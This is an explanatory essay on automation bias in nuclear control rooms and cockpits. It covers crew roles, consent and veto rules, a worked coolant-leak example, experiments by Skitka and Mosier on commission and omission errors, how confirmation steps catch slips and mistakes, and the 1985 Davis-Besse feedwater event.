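# Automation bias and human confirmation of machine-proposed actions in cockpits and nuclear control rooms

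## Who decides in a reactor control room and a cockpit

In aviation and nuclear power, software commonly monitors an aircraft, a block of airspace or a reactor plant, works out what is wrong or what should happen next, and proposes an action, or a diagnosis that implies one, for a person to approve. The point at which the proposal waits for approval is a confirmation gate. Engineers build these gates because machines make mistakes and because someone has to be accountable for the result.

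The arrangement assumes that the person who approves a proposal has verified it by consulting the readings that would show whether it is right. But a person can press "confirm" without consulting anything. One name for this is automation bias, which means using a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. How easy verification is depends a good deal on who is in the room and how much of the work the machine has already done.

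### The reactor crew

Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a research report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cite a count of over 8,000 displays and controls in a typical reactor control room, including more than 1,000 alarm tiles and 2,000 switches. That is more than one person can watch, so the crew divides the work. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text on one family of American reactors, describes a typical division, though every company has its own titles and rules.

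Two reactor operators usually work the panels of each reactor. The "operator at the controls" watches the plant, makes routine adjustments to power, level and pressure, and may not leave until a colleague takes over. The other operator runs tests and handles any work that would distract from the panels. Both work under the unit supervisor, who holds a senior operator's licence and is in charge of that reactor. The shift manager is responsible for the safe running of the whole plant and declares an emergency if necessary. Outside the control room, operators without a licence read local gauges and operate equipment by hand.

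The shift technical adviser is somewhat outside this chain of command. The post was created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to give every shift someone who understands reactor physics and thermodynamics. The adviser advises the crew when the plant behaves abnormally, and need not hold an operating licence. The adviser's job comes closer than anyone else's on the shift to asking whether a diagnosis makes sense.

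Written procedures govern nearly everything the crew does. For a complex or rare task, the operator keeps the procedure in hand, circles each step before reading it, performs it, then strikes through the circle. Alarms have their own procedures. On an unexpected alarm, the operator silences the horn and reports the alarm to the supervisor, who repeats the report back. After taking any immediate action and checking that no other alarm has arrived at the same time, the operator acknowledges the alarm and turns to the response procedure. That procedure includes checking redundant instruments to establish whether the alarm is valid, which is verification in the strict sense and is required for any unexpected alarm. After a reactor trip (an emergency shutdown), when the plant is changing fastest, alarms can arrive by the dozen, and the crew suspends the formal routine until the rate becomes manageable,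 though operators still judge which alarms matter.

Control room rules mostly require permission for actions that add risk, and deliberately leave operators free to put the reactor in a safe state. To change the reactor's power, an operator needs the supervisor's approval, direct oversight by a senior operator, and the agreement of another licensed operator watching the action. If safety is in jeopardy, the NRC manual expects any licensed operator to shut the reactor down without asking. Operators may also take manual control when an automatic controller has failed and immediate action is needed.

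### Two pilots, and a controller on the ground

An airliner's two pilots divide the work differently. At any moment one is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring, and the captain may be either. Under *AC 120-71B* (2017), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the pilot flying manages the flight path and stays engaged in that task even when the autopilot is steering. The pilot monitoring follows the flight path and the state of the aircraft's systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary.

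The monitoring pilot follows a script when intervening. If the aircraft drifts above its approach path, the monitoring pilot calls "1-dot high" (a dot is a mark on the instrument) and expects the pilot flying to answer "correcting" and then correct the path. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two calls in a row, the airline's procedures can direct the monitoring pilot to take control and break off the landing.

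The nuclear crew tries to agree before anyone moves a switch, whereas the monitoring pilot often catches an error already under way. But some airlines drill a sequence of "confirm, activate, monitor, intervene" for changes of autopilot mode, which puts agreement before the action. Much of the monitoring, though, consists of comparing the autopilot's mode display with what the aircraft is doing, and known pitch and power settings with current performance. The FAA also wants pilots to consider that the main flight displays may be wrong and to keep looking for evidence that confirms or contradicts them, which is demanding for a pilot who also has to answer the radio.

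Cockpit systems propose actions under tighter time limits than most reactor software. In *The Initial Development of a Computerized Operator Support System*, Lew, Boring and colleagues (2014) cite the Traffic Collision Avoidance System as an aviation forerunner of the aids they want for reactors. Early versions gave pilots the altitudes and paths of nearby aircraft. Current versions also issue resolution advisories, which prescribe a manoeuvre to avoid a collision and leave the pilot seconds to respond.

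An air traffic controller keeps the aircraft in one block of airspace a safe distance apart and in a workable order, mostly by watching a surveillance display and giving pilots instructions by radio. The pilot reads each instruction back, and the controller listens for mistakes. Software can warn that two flight paths will converge, or suggest an order of arrival. If the controller accepts a suggestion, a pilot must then carry it out as an instruction, so two people have a chance to catch a bad one. But the pilot sees much less of the surrounding traffic than the controller does, and is poorly placed to object to anything but an obvious error.

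### What the machine takes over

Arguments about how to share such work go back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts, in an article on a better air traffic control system, listed what people do better and what machines do better. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, considers the list well out of date, because sensors and computers now surpass people at many of the things Fitts said people did better. A more durable approach, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides the work by stage into four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it (which means diagnosis when something has broken), choosing an action and carrying it out.

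Reactor plants already have equipment at each stage. Watkins and colleagues quote an earlier mapping in which alarm systems automate monitoring and detection, operator support software does part of the diagnosis, computerised procedures do part of the planning, and process controllers carry out the actions. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, distinguishes the type of automation (which stage the machine supports) from its level (how control is divided between person and machine at that stage). Together they give the degree of automation, which is how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to carrying out the action.

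Looking only at the last stage makes that degree easy to misjudge. A program that cannot move a valve still makes most of the decision if it selects the relevant readings, identifies the fault and chooses the remedy, leaving the operator only to approve or reject it. The FAA's design standard chapter *Automation* requires that users keep an active role through meaningful tasks at every level of automation, which it says is necessary because nobody can stay aware of a system passively. It is fair to ask of any confirmation gate whether approving or rejecting a proposal counts as a meaningful task.

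Many machine decisions never reach a person. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes the control of a nuclear plant as a set of nested loops. In the innermost loop, a simple controller holds the level of a tank by adjusting a valve thousands of times a day without human approval. Around it, a safety loop shuts the plant down automatically when something goes wrong. People interpret the plant's state and decide what to do only in the wider loop, which runs through the control room. Bye places most of the possible uses of artificial intelligence in this wider loop, from filtering large numbers of alarms to diagnosis, procedures and action.

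### Consent and veto

An automated system that proposes an action can either wait for a person's approval or proceed unless someone objects. NRC guidance, which Watkins and colleagues reproduce, describes a five-step scale from manual to autonomous operation, and two of its middle steps roughly match these two rules. In operation by consent, operators direct the automation to act, approve its actions and supervise it closely. In operation by exception, the system runs essentially by itself, but operators must approve critical decisions and may intervene.

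In a timed veto, the machine announces a specific action, waits for a fixed interval, say thirty seconds, and acts unless a person stops it. This is narrower than operation by exception, in which the machine need not announce each action or pause before it.

Consent and veto differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is on the telephone, an action that needs consent does not happen, which is safe if the plant can wait and dangerous if it can't. An action subject only to a veto goes ahead, whether or not it is right. Consent is probably the safer rule for actions that are hard to undo, but its advantage depends on the operator being willing to withhold it. If the crew approves every proposal out of habit, the system does what it would have done autonomously, only slightly later.

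### One leak, from sensor to valve

Lew and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory built a prototype support system on a reactor simulator. Its design is a good guide to the path a proposal takes. The prototype covers the chemical and volume control system, the pipework that draws water out of the reactor's cooling circuit, cleans it and pumps it back. The valve and the flow figures below are invented.

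Water leaves the cooling circuit at 75 gallons a minute, passes through a demineraliser (a bed of resin that removes impurities) and collects in a tank. Pumps return it to the reactor, also at 75 gallons a minute. A drain valve beside the demineraliser has failed to shut tightly, and 5 gallons a minute leak through it into a drain tank.

Sensors first measure the two flows and the level in the collecting tank. Equal flows in and out should hold the level steady, but the tank is losing 5 gallons a minute. The software detects the trend and displays a warning of lost coolant, possibly before any ordinary alarm has reached its threshold. An attentive operator could see the same thing, since the prototype always displays sixteen trend lines.

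Lew and colleagues put a separate step, validation, between detection and diagnosis: is the fault in the plant or in a sensor? The arithmetic shows why. The tank's rate of change is the inflow, less the outflow, less the leak:

75 − 75 − 5 = −5 gallons a minute.

Now suppose there is no leak, and the inflow meter shows 75 when the true flow is 70. The tank again loses 5 gallons a minute. A level sensor that drifts slowly downwards would produce the same readings with no water missing. Operators can't distinguish these explanations using only the two flows and the level. If the drain valve is leaking, the drain tank must be filling, so checking that tank distinguishes a leak from the two instrument faults. This is probably the best point in the sequence for a person to catch an error, but they have to check an instrument that the warning may not mention.

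What the crew should do depends on the diagnosis. *Operator Support Technologies for Fault Tolerance and Resilence* (Vilim, 2016) describes a case from the same kind of system in which a failed temperature sensor creates the appearance of a cooling problem. The diagnostic software identifies the sensor, and the operator switches the affected control valve to manual, so the crew does not have to isolate the line.

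The next step is the diagnosis, which the prototype's sample message gives as a "99.9% probability of leak in Demineralizer Loop". Any such figure holds only if the sensors are right and the true fault is one the software can represent. Lew and colleagues list identifying those faults as work still to do. At this step, an operator or the technical adviser can ask what else would fit the readings.

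In this case, the software then recommends a procedure for abnormal conditions and a way round the leak, which is to open a bypass and then shut the valve that feeds the demineraliser. The screen shows the message, highlights the suspect part of the piping diagram and counts down the time left before the fault forces a shutdown or other automatic protective action. If the tank holds 400 gallons above the level that triggers this action, the countdown starts at 80 minutes. Even when the diagnosis is correct, the screen can mislabel a valve or omit a caution. The operator can check the valve's number against the diagram, and the procedure's entry conditions against the state of the plant.

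The operator then approves the proposed action, under the supervisor's direction. The recommending software in the prototype never acts by itself. The procedure screen lets the operator execute steps one at a time or press a "run" button that carries out several in succession. One press may therefore approve a single valve movement or several, and when it approves several, the operator has less time to notice that an early step has gone wrong.

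During execution, the control system sends commands to the valves, but a valve may stick. The label "closed" on the screen may come from a switch on the valve or only from the command to close it, and an operator who knows which can judge how far to trust the label.

Feedback from the tank levels is the crew's best evidence of whether its response worked. If the diagnosis was right and the valves moved, the collecting tank's level steadies and the drain tank stops filling. If the collecting tank's level keeps falling, the crew has to start again with less than 80 minutes left. Recovery comes later, when maintenance staff repair the drain valve and the operators put the demineraliser back into service.

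### Three ways to show the same leak

The operator knows the plant only through the panels and screens, where the leak can appear in three forms. One is a raw parameter, a measured value with little processing, such as a tank level of 41 percent. Under the NRC manual, operators report these readings in a fixed order of parameter, value, units and trend, so that a colleague hears the number and its direction together.

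A derived indication is a lamp, label, alarm or diagnosis that equipment computes from measurements or commands by fixed rules. For example, a tile marked "tank level low" lights when the level drops below a set point. It stays dark when the level is one percent above that point, even if the water is falling fast. Derived indications can mislead, but they always follow rules that somebody can look up.

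A generated description is text that a language model writes to tell the operator what is happening and what it proposes to do. For the leak it might read: "Tank level is falling because the demineraliser drain valve is leaking. Recommend bypassing the demineraliser." Laboratories have built working examples. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that takes current measurements from a test loop and the values predicted by a computer model of the loop, then writes an interpretation with advice for the operators. In *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent*, Han, Yu and Kim (2025) go further, working towards a language-model agent that detects and mitigates faults in real time.

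The sentence about the drain valve is much easier to take in than two flows and a trend line, and it gives a cause, which the low-level tile does not. An engineer who doubts the tile can find its sensor and set point, but the sentence has no set point to find, so an operator who doubts it has to go and look at the drain tank.

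## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Checking the drain tank might take an operator a minute or two. If the diagnostic software is good, the tank will usually be filling, as the diagnosis implies, so skipping the check usually does no harm. This makes automation bias hard to study. A researcher has to decide when skipping the check is a mistake, and then work out whether people skipped it, though their behaviour often looks the same either way.

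Most experiments study automation bias through two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice when available evidence contradicts it. For example, an operator might bypass the demineraliser because the software identifies it as the fault, even though the drain tank is not filling. An omission error is missing an event because the machine did not flag it. If the drain valve leaks and the software gives no warning, an operator who has come to depend on warnings may overlook the falling trend line until an ordinary alarm sounds.

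Either error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available to the crew. If all the instrument readings in the room are consistent with the software's wrong diagnosis, a crew that accepts it makes an error that checking would not have prevented.

### When a check is worth making

Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Complacency can go on for months without producing an error. Automation bias concerns how a person reaches a decision, so it can affect an operator who watches the screen closely but reads only the recommendation. The two overlap in omission errors, where a person misses an event because they weren't watching for it. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both depend on where people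 direct their attention and occur in experts as well as novices.

The word "warrant" in the definition of complacency needs a standard behind it, since nobody can check everything. Ordinary expected-value arithmetic supplies one. Let p be the chance that a proposal is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L the loss from carrying out a wrong proposal, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

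p × d × L > c.

Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of 100 units, a check takes effort equivalent to 1 unit, and the check catches nine wrong proposals in ten. If p is the probability that a proposal is wrong, checking is worthwhile when p × 0.9 × 100 is greater than 1, or when p is above about 1.1 percent. If the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time, each check prevents a loss of 4.5 units on average, so checking is worthwhile. If the machine is wrong once in a thousand proposals, each check prevents a loss of 0.09 units on average, and an operator who skips it is relying sensibly on a good aid. But if a wrong action causes a loss of 10,000 units, the threshold drops to about one wrong proposal in 9,000, and the operator should check the same machine every time.

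d depends on which reading the operator consults. In the leak example, checking the drain tank gives a high d, while rereading the collecting tank's level gives a d close to zero and isn't worth doing however high the stakes. An operator can therefore spend several minutes reading instruments without verifying the proposal.

The downside of checking, c, includes the time the check takes, the attention it takes away from the operator's other work, the damage a fault does while the crew waits, and the chance that a hurried check will lead the operator to reject a correct proposal. Researchers call the habit of rejecting good automated advice algorithm aversion, and it can be as harmful as following bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By that account, the ship's combat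 system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted its own wrong judgement.

The hardest quantity to know is p, which an operator mostly estimates from experience. A run of correct proposals is weaker evidence than it feels. A machine that is wrong once in 90 proposals, the threshold in the example, still has about a 5 percent chance of making 270 correct proposals in a row. An operator would need to see roughly that many without an error to be reasonably confident that checking was no longer worthwhile. Nobody will see that many proposals for rare plant faults, so the operator has to rely on the designer's tests or on trust.

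The same rule applies to omission errors if p is the chance that an unannounced event has occurred since the operator last looked. In practice, the two cases differ because a proposal at least reminds the operator that there is a decision to make.

A single error is weak evidence of automation bias, because someone who checks as often as the rule requires will still occasionally approve a wrong proposal. To find a bias, a researcher needs error rates over many events, a comparison group that works without the machine, and preferably some indication of whether people consulted the evidence.

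### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues at NASA and elsewhere ran an experiment with most of these features, described in her final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty undergraduates sat at a simplified flight simulator. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol aligned with a moving target using a joystick. They also watched a map, pressing a coloured button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point, and a set of gauges, pressing a button when a needle entered a red zone. Each student did eight trials of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all.

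Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could miss events and give faulty directives, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no message for 6 of the 100 events, and for another 6 it gave a wrong directive that the gauges or map contradicted. When the aid and the instruments conflicted, it was therefore rational to follow the instruments, and all the aided students later recalled correctly that the instruments were reliable.

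Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong directives. Only one of the 39 in this analysis followed none, and nearly half followed five or six. Aided students also missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18. The omission result is probably more important, because the comparison group shows that the events were easy enough to notice for someone who expected no help. No such comparison is possible for the wrong directives, since students without the aid received none.

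Yet the students with the aid did better overall, as the averages show.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events: correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 unannounced events: noticed | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 wrong directives: not followed | 2.08 | no directives |
| All 100 events: correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided group gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other twelve, a net gain of about 5. (The unaided group's total implies that it received full credit on the six events where the aided group received wrong directives.) This total counts every event equally. The advantage disappears if mistakes on the twelve difficult events are a little under twice as serious as mistakes on the ordinary ones. In a reactor or an aircraft they might well be more serious, since designers tend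 to automate familiar cases first and the aid is most likely to fail on something unusual.

Two of the report's figures conflict. The discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 percent, but they missed a mean of 2.44 out of 6, which makes it 59 percent. The mean is almost certainly right, because the 3.56 events they caught, added to 83.03 and 2.08, give exactly the overall score of 88.67. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in a journal in 1999, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of that paper, gives 41 percent missed, which matches the mean. The students also followed 65 percent of the wrong directives, so that figure was probably put in the wrong sentence by mistake.

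The unaided students missed only 3 percent of the six unannounced events, but that is not a fair estimate of how often an unaided person makes a mistake. They answered just 82 percent of the ordinary events correctly. Scoring may explain much of the gap, because any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event, even the wrong button, whereas an ordinary event required the right one. Skitka scored both groups the same way, so the comparison between them holds.

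### Were the students being unreasonable?

It isn't obvious that the students should have checked every directive. The aid issued 94 directives, of which 6 were wrong, or about 1 in 16. The gauges were always accurate, so a glance at them would expose nearly every wrong directive. Checking was therefore worthwhile if the harm from a mistake was more than about 16 times the effort of a glance. That would obviously be true in a cockpit, but it may not have been for students taking part for course credit, with a joystick to attend to and no aircraft to lose.

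There is some evidence against this defence. The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that its directives were correct about 82 percent of the time. By that estimate nearly one directive in five was wrong, so checking was worthwhile even if a mistake was only about six times as bad as having to glance at the gauges. The students also don't seem to have used the attention they saved for anything useful. If they were skipping the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it was not significantly better than that of the students without the aid. The two groups rated the work as equally difficult and reported the same effort.

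Questionnaires after the session suggest another explanation. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). Skitka compared this to social loafing, the drop in individual effort when people share responsibility for a task, with the computer as the other member of the group. With 39 students and a questionnaire given afterwards, it's hard to tell whether off-loading caused the errors or whether students who had relied on the aid all session were simply describing what they had done.

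Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions. This is what one would expect if distrust leads people to check. In the text, Skitka interprets the result the opposite way, saying that the most trusting students made the fewest errors, and calls the overall results somewhat contradictory. Based on the labels in the report's table, I see no contradiction.

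### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A student who follows a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked, noticed the conflict and believed the computer anyway. The button press is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A person who didn't look needs to be shown the evidence, but someone who saw it and discounted it would presumably do so again.

Skitka tried to separate these explanations with three written scenarios that gave people the gauge readings. If people discount gauges in favour of computers, they should still side with the computer when they see both. If they just don't look at the gauges, the bias should disappear.

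In the aircraft scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Skitka first made sure each student understood what the computer and the gauges implied. The students then made 18 choices, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges, and with the nearest airport either close or far away. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The design was balanced, so a student with no preference would average zero.

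The average score was 0.01. Students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, and they showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Individual scores, however, clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer, and these leanings cancelled out in the average.

The other scenarios gave similar averages, −0.01 among 69 students imagining a car with an engine warning and 0.04 among 61 students imagining themselves as the shift supervisor of a nuclear plant. In these scenarios, Skitka varied which source called for action. In the nuclear scenario, either the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal, or the gauges indicated overheating while the computer reported no problem. Students tended to follow the computer when it recommended the shutdown (an average of 0.36) and the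 gauges when they implied one (−0.38). This tendency was stronger when a failure to shut down might release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students preferred to pull over, but only in a safe neighbourhood.

This preference for action makes the flight simulator results harder to interpret, because the aid's directives always called for a button press and the gauges often implied doing nothing. Some of the commission errors may come from a preference for acting, regardless of who or what suggests the action. In the nuclear scenario, the preference is fairly defensible because an unnecessary shutdown loses electricity and money, while an overheating core could do much more harm. It would be less defensible if the proposed action were to open a valve that the crew can't easily close again.

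Skitka concluded that commission errors come from a failure to look for other evidence, which she called short-circuited analysis, and not from discounting that evidence. The scenarios support this, though less strongly than she suggests. Telling students that the computer is right 50 percent of the time and the gauges 80 percent encourages them to compare the two numbers. The students also had no joystick to operate and no time pressure. Skitka confirmed that they understood the gauge readings, whereas a busy person might glance at a gauge without taking it in. The safer conclusion is that people who have properly taken in contrary evidence don't systematically discount it. Getting them to take it in is a separate problem, and in another of Skitka's experiments, adding the word "verify" to the aid's messages did not reduce commission errors.

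### Pilots who remembered evidence that wasn't there

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots for automation bias in a study published in 1998. The pilots flew simulated flights in a cockpit with modern electronic displays and encountered both unannounced events and false messages. One false message reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine because of the message.

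The pilots' decision not to wait after the fire warning contradicted their own judgment. On a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The danger of delay might seem to justify their decision, but it is harder to excuse than if it had failed only a researcher's standard.

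When describing how they had reached their decisions, many of the pilots were likely to "remember" cues that had not been present, apparently because those cues would normally accompany a fire. This makes self-reports a seriously flawed measure of verification. A crew interviewed after an incident may sincerely describe a cross-check that never happened, and someone who signs next to "indications verified" may be similarly mistaken. Records of which displays a person opened or where they looked are better evidence, though they can't show that the person understood the reading.

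Mosier and colleagues also found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, however, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, and it may only mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that in hiring, emphasising to users that the final decision was theirs didn't help either. A rule that names the operator as responsible for an approval may therefore settle who takes the blame without making the approval more careful.

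Air traffic controllers have also made omission errors. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), gave experienced controllers a simulated traffic display and an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked reliably, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. The student experiment found the same pattern.

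### Does expertise protect people?

The student experiments may be a poor guide to licensed professionals, because the undergraduates had nothing at stake and, under the rule for checking, skipping the check is sensible when L is low. Pilots and controllers with years of experience made the same kinds of error, which is a partial answer to this objection. However, they were also in simulators and knew that no one would die.

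Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. Some found strong automation bias, and others found little or none. Results differed even among studies in which experts accepted or rejected a single option suggested by the computer. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that the studies differ in ways that are not clear from their descriptions. Many describe the task poorly, remove its context, or test people who would never do it in practice.

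Ziadeh and Knoche also point out that experts can sometimes decide from the raw data, as a clinician might choose a treatment from a patient's measurements, and so depend less on the system's explanation of its advice. Overload also seems to matter. People with too much to process may accept whatever the system recommends or stop using it, and Ziadeh and Knoche write that nobody yet understands why people respond differently.

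In the most direct recent comparison, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. Each person tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues think military training and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it. Cadets are also not yet officers, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and people who choose West Point may already have differed from their peers.

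The order of events in the survey matters more for a control room. Everyone looked at the target and committed to an answer before seeing any advice. This is a good way to measure whether advice sways people, because the data show when someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But it rules out the failure that Skitka thought was most important, not looking in the first place. Operators usually see the machine's proposal first at a confirmation gate, so a cadet who stuck to an earlier answer in the survey might still approve a proposal there without making a judgement of their own.

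In a 2023 study described by BrainFacts, 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in MRI scans of knees, a task close to their normal work. With the help of AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. By that estimate, the bias caused a little under 2 wrong readings in every 100, while the AI prevented about 9.

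Expertise probably encourages checking in some ways and discourages it in others. An experienced operator reads a gauge faster and knows which gauge would expose a mistake, so a check takes less time and is more likely to catch an error. But years of watching the machine be right also lower the operator's estimate of how often it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This suggests that an expert who has worked for years with an excellent aid could be more prone to automation bias than a newcomer, particularly if the expert has never seen the aid fail.

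## Confirmation steps and the errors they catch

An expert who has never seen an automated aid fail may approve its next proposal without much thought, so designers usually add a confirmation step, such as a warning, a second button or a question. The errors a step catches depend largely on what the operator has to do to get past it. Steps that differ in this way can still look much the same on a screen, and a manager may count any of them as human approval.

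### What the operator has to do

In a variant of the leaking drain valve example, the software is wrong. The collecting tank's level sensor has drifted and no water is missing, but the software diagnoses a leak and proposes bypassing the demineraliser.

The lightest confirmation step is a reminder, the word "verify" displayed beside the proposed action. The operator can check the proposal or ignore the reminder and press "accept".

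After the operator presses "accept", a box appears with the question "Are you sure?", and the operator presses again. This second step takes about a second and gives the operator no new information.

With select-then-execute, the operator selects an action, the display shows what the system is about to do, and nothing moves until the operator presses "execute". On the leak screen, the preview might show the new flow path as a dotted line on the piping diagram. The preview helps only if the operator looks at it and it contains something that would reveal the error. Here it would show the right valves for a leak, so it wouldn't reveal that no leak exists.

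An interlock blocks the action unless the plant's state meets a set condition. For example, the software could block isolation of the demineraliser unless the drain tank's level has risen. An interlock works even if the operator isn't paying attention, but an engineer has to think of the condition in advance and the sensors have to be right. It will also sometimes block a correct action, which in an emergency can be worse than allowing a wrong one.

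The most demanding step requires the operator to supply evidence. For example, the "accept" button might stay grey until the operator types in the drain tank's level. Unless they make up a number, they have to find the reading, and a steady level contradicts the diagnosis. Written alarm procedures that require a reactor crew to check redundant instruments apply the same idea. But an operator can copy a number without thinking about it, and the designer has to ask for a reading that doesn't come from the faulty sensor, as the collecting tank's level would.

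An operator can get past a reminder, a second key press or a preview without checking any readings, and an interlock checks the readings automatically. Only a step that demands evidence requires the operator to verify the proposed action before approving it.

### Slips and mistakes

A slip is a wrong action with a right intention, as when an operator means to press "reject" but presses "accept". A mistake is a wrong intention carried out correctly, as when an operator wrongly believes that a healthy demineraliser is leaking and isolates it.

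An "Are you sure?" prompt can catch a slip, in which the operator selects an action they didn't intend. An operator who reads the prompt has a good chance of noticing that the action on the screen differs from the one they had in mind. The prompt doesn't help with a mistake, in which the operator intended the wrong action, because they confirm it based on the same belief that led them to choose it.

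Even slips can get past a confirmation step. If the prompt has the same wording for every action, it gives the operator nothing to compare with the action they intended. If the "yes" button always appears in the same place, selecting an action and confirming it can become a single habitual movement that the operator finishes before reading the prompt.

Ordinary confirmation boxes suit software in which the person starts the action, such as deleting a file, and the likely error is clicking on the wrong thing. When a machine proposes the action, the operator often forms the intention by reading the proposal. If the machine's diagnosis is wrong and the operator believes it, the approval is a mistake rather than a slip. Slips still happen, for instance when an operator approves the wrong item in a list. But a confirmation step for machine proposals exists mainly to catch the machine's errors,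 and asking "are you sure?" is a weak way to catch them.

A prompt can still catch a mistake if it presents a fact the operator didn't expect. The table lists what each step can be expected to do, based on how it works. Actual catch rates would depend on the wording, the panel and the operator.

| Step | Against a slip | Against a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to verify | Weak, since it doesn't name the action | Works only if the operator goes and looks |
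| Second key press | Good if the prompt names the action and the operator reads it | Weak, since the operator is already sure |
| Select-then-execute | Good if the operator looks at the preview | Works if the preview shows an unexpected consequence |
| Interlock | Works if the wrong action fails the test | Works if the wrong action fails the test |
| Operator supplies evidence | Fair, mainly because it slows the operator down | Good if the reading bears on the diagnosis |

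### Davis-Besse, 1985

At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which was running at 90 percent power. Feedwater is the water the steam generators boil to carry heat from the reactor. Thirty seconds later the reactor shut down automatically. Soon afterwards the main steam valves closed without cause, which cut off the steam that drove the other pump. Steam generators of this design can boil dry in as little as five minutes, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985).

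The operator watching the steam generators saw the water levels falling and knew that an automatic system would soon start the emergency feedwater. He had been trained to start such a system by hand if he expected it to start anyway, which in this case would save water. He asked the shift supervisor for permission, got it, and went to a panel behind the main console. The panel had five identical pairs of buttons. He meant to press the fourth pair, for low water level, but pressed the top pair, for low steam pressure. This signaled a broken steam line at both steam generators, so the system shut off emergency feedwater to both, as designed for that case.

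This was a clear slip. The supervisor checked the operator's intention, which was right, so the approval could not catch the mistaken press. A prompt after the press that read "Isolate both steam generators?" would probably have stopped the operator, because that was the opposite of what he wanted. A generic "Are you sure?" might not have, because he believed he had pressed the right control.

The panel made the slip easy. The buttons were small and at knee height, and their labels, such as "SG 1-1 LOW STM PRESS", named a plant condition without describing what the button did. The operator had never started the system by hand, and the simulator he had trained on didn't include it. In January 1985 the plant's owner, Toledo Edison, had told the commission that these buttons were among the main items needing improvement. The company's own analysis had considered an operator error with the same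 result. It planned to finish improving the buttons by the end of a refuelling outage in late 1986.

An interlock could have blocked the command, which treated both generators as having lost pressure even though steam pressure was high enough to open the safety valves on the steam lines. But operators have manual buttons partly for occasions when the sensors or the automatic logic fail, and an interlock that relied on the same sensors could disable the buttons when the crew needed them. A warning that the operator could override would avoid this, but it would add another prompt in an already noisy room.

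Plant records show that one channel of the automatic system had begun the correct response to low water four seconds before the operator pressed the buttons. He had meant to get ahead of the automation, but his low-pressure command took priority and cancelled the correct action on that channel.

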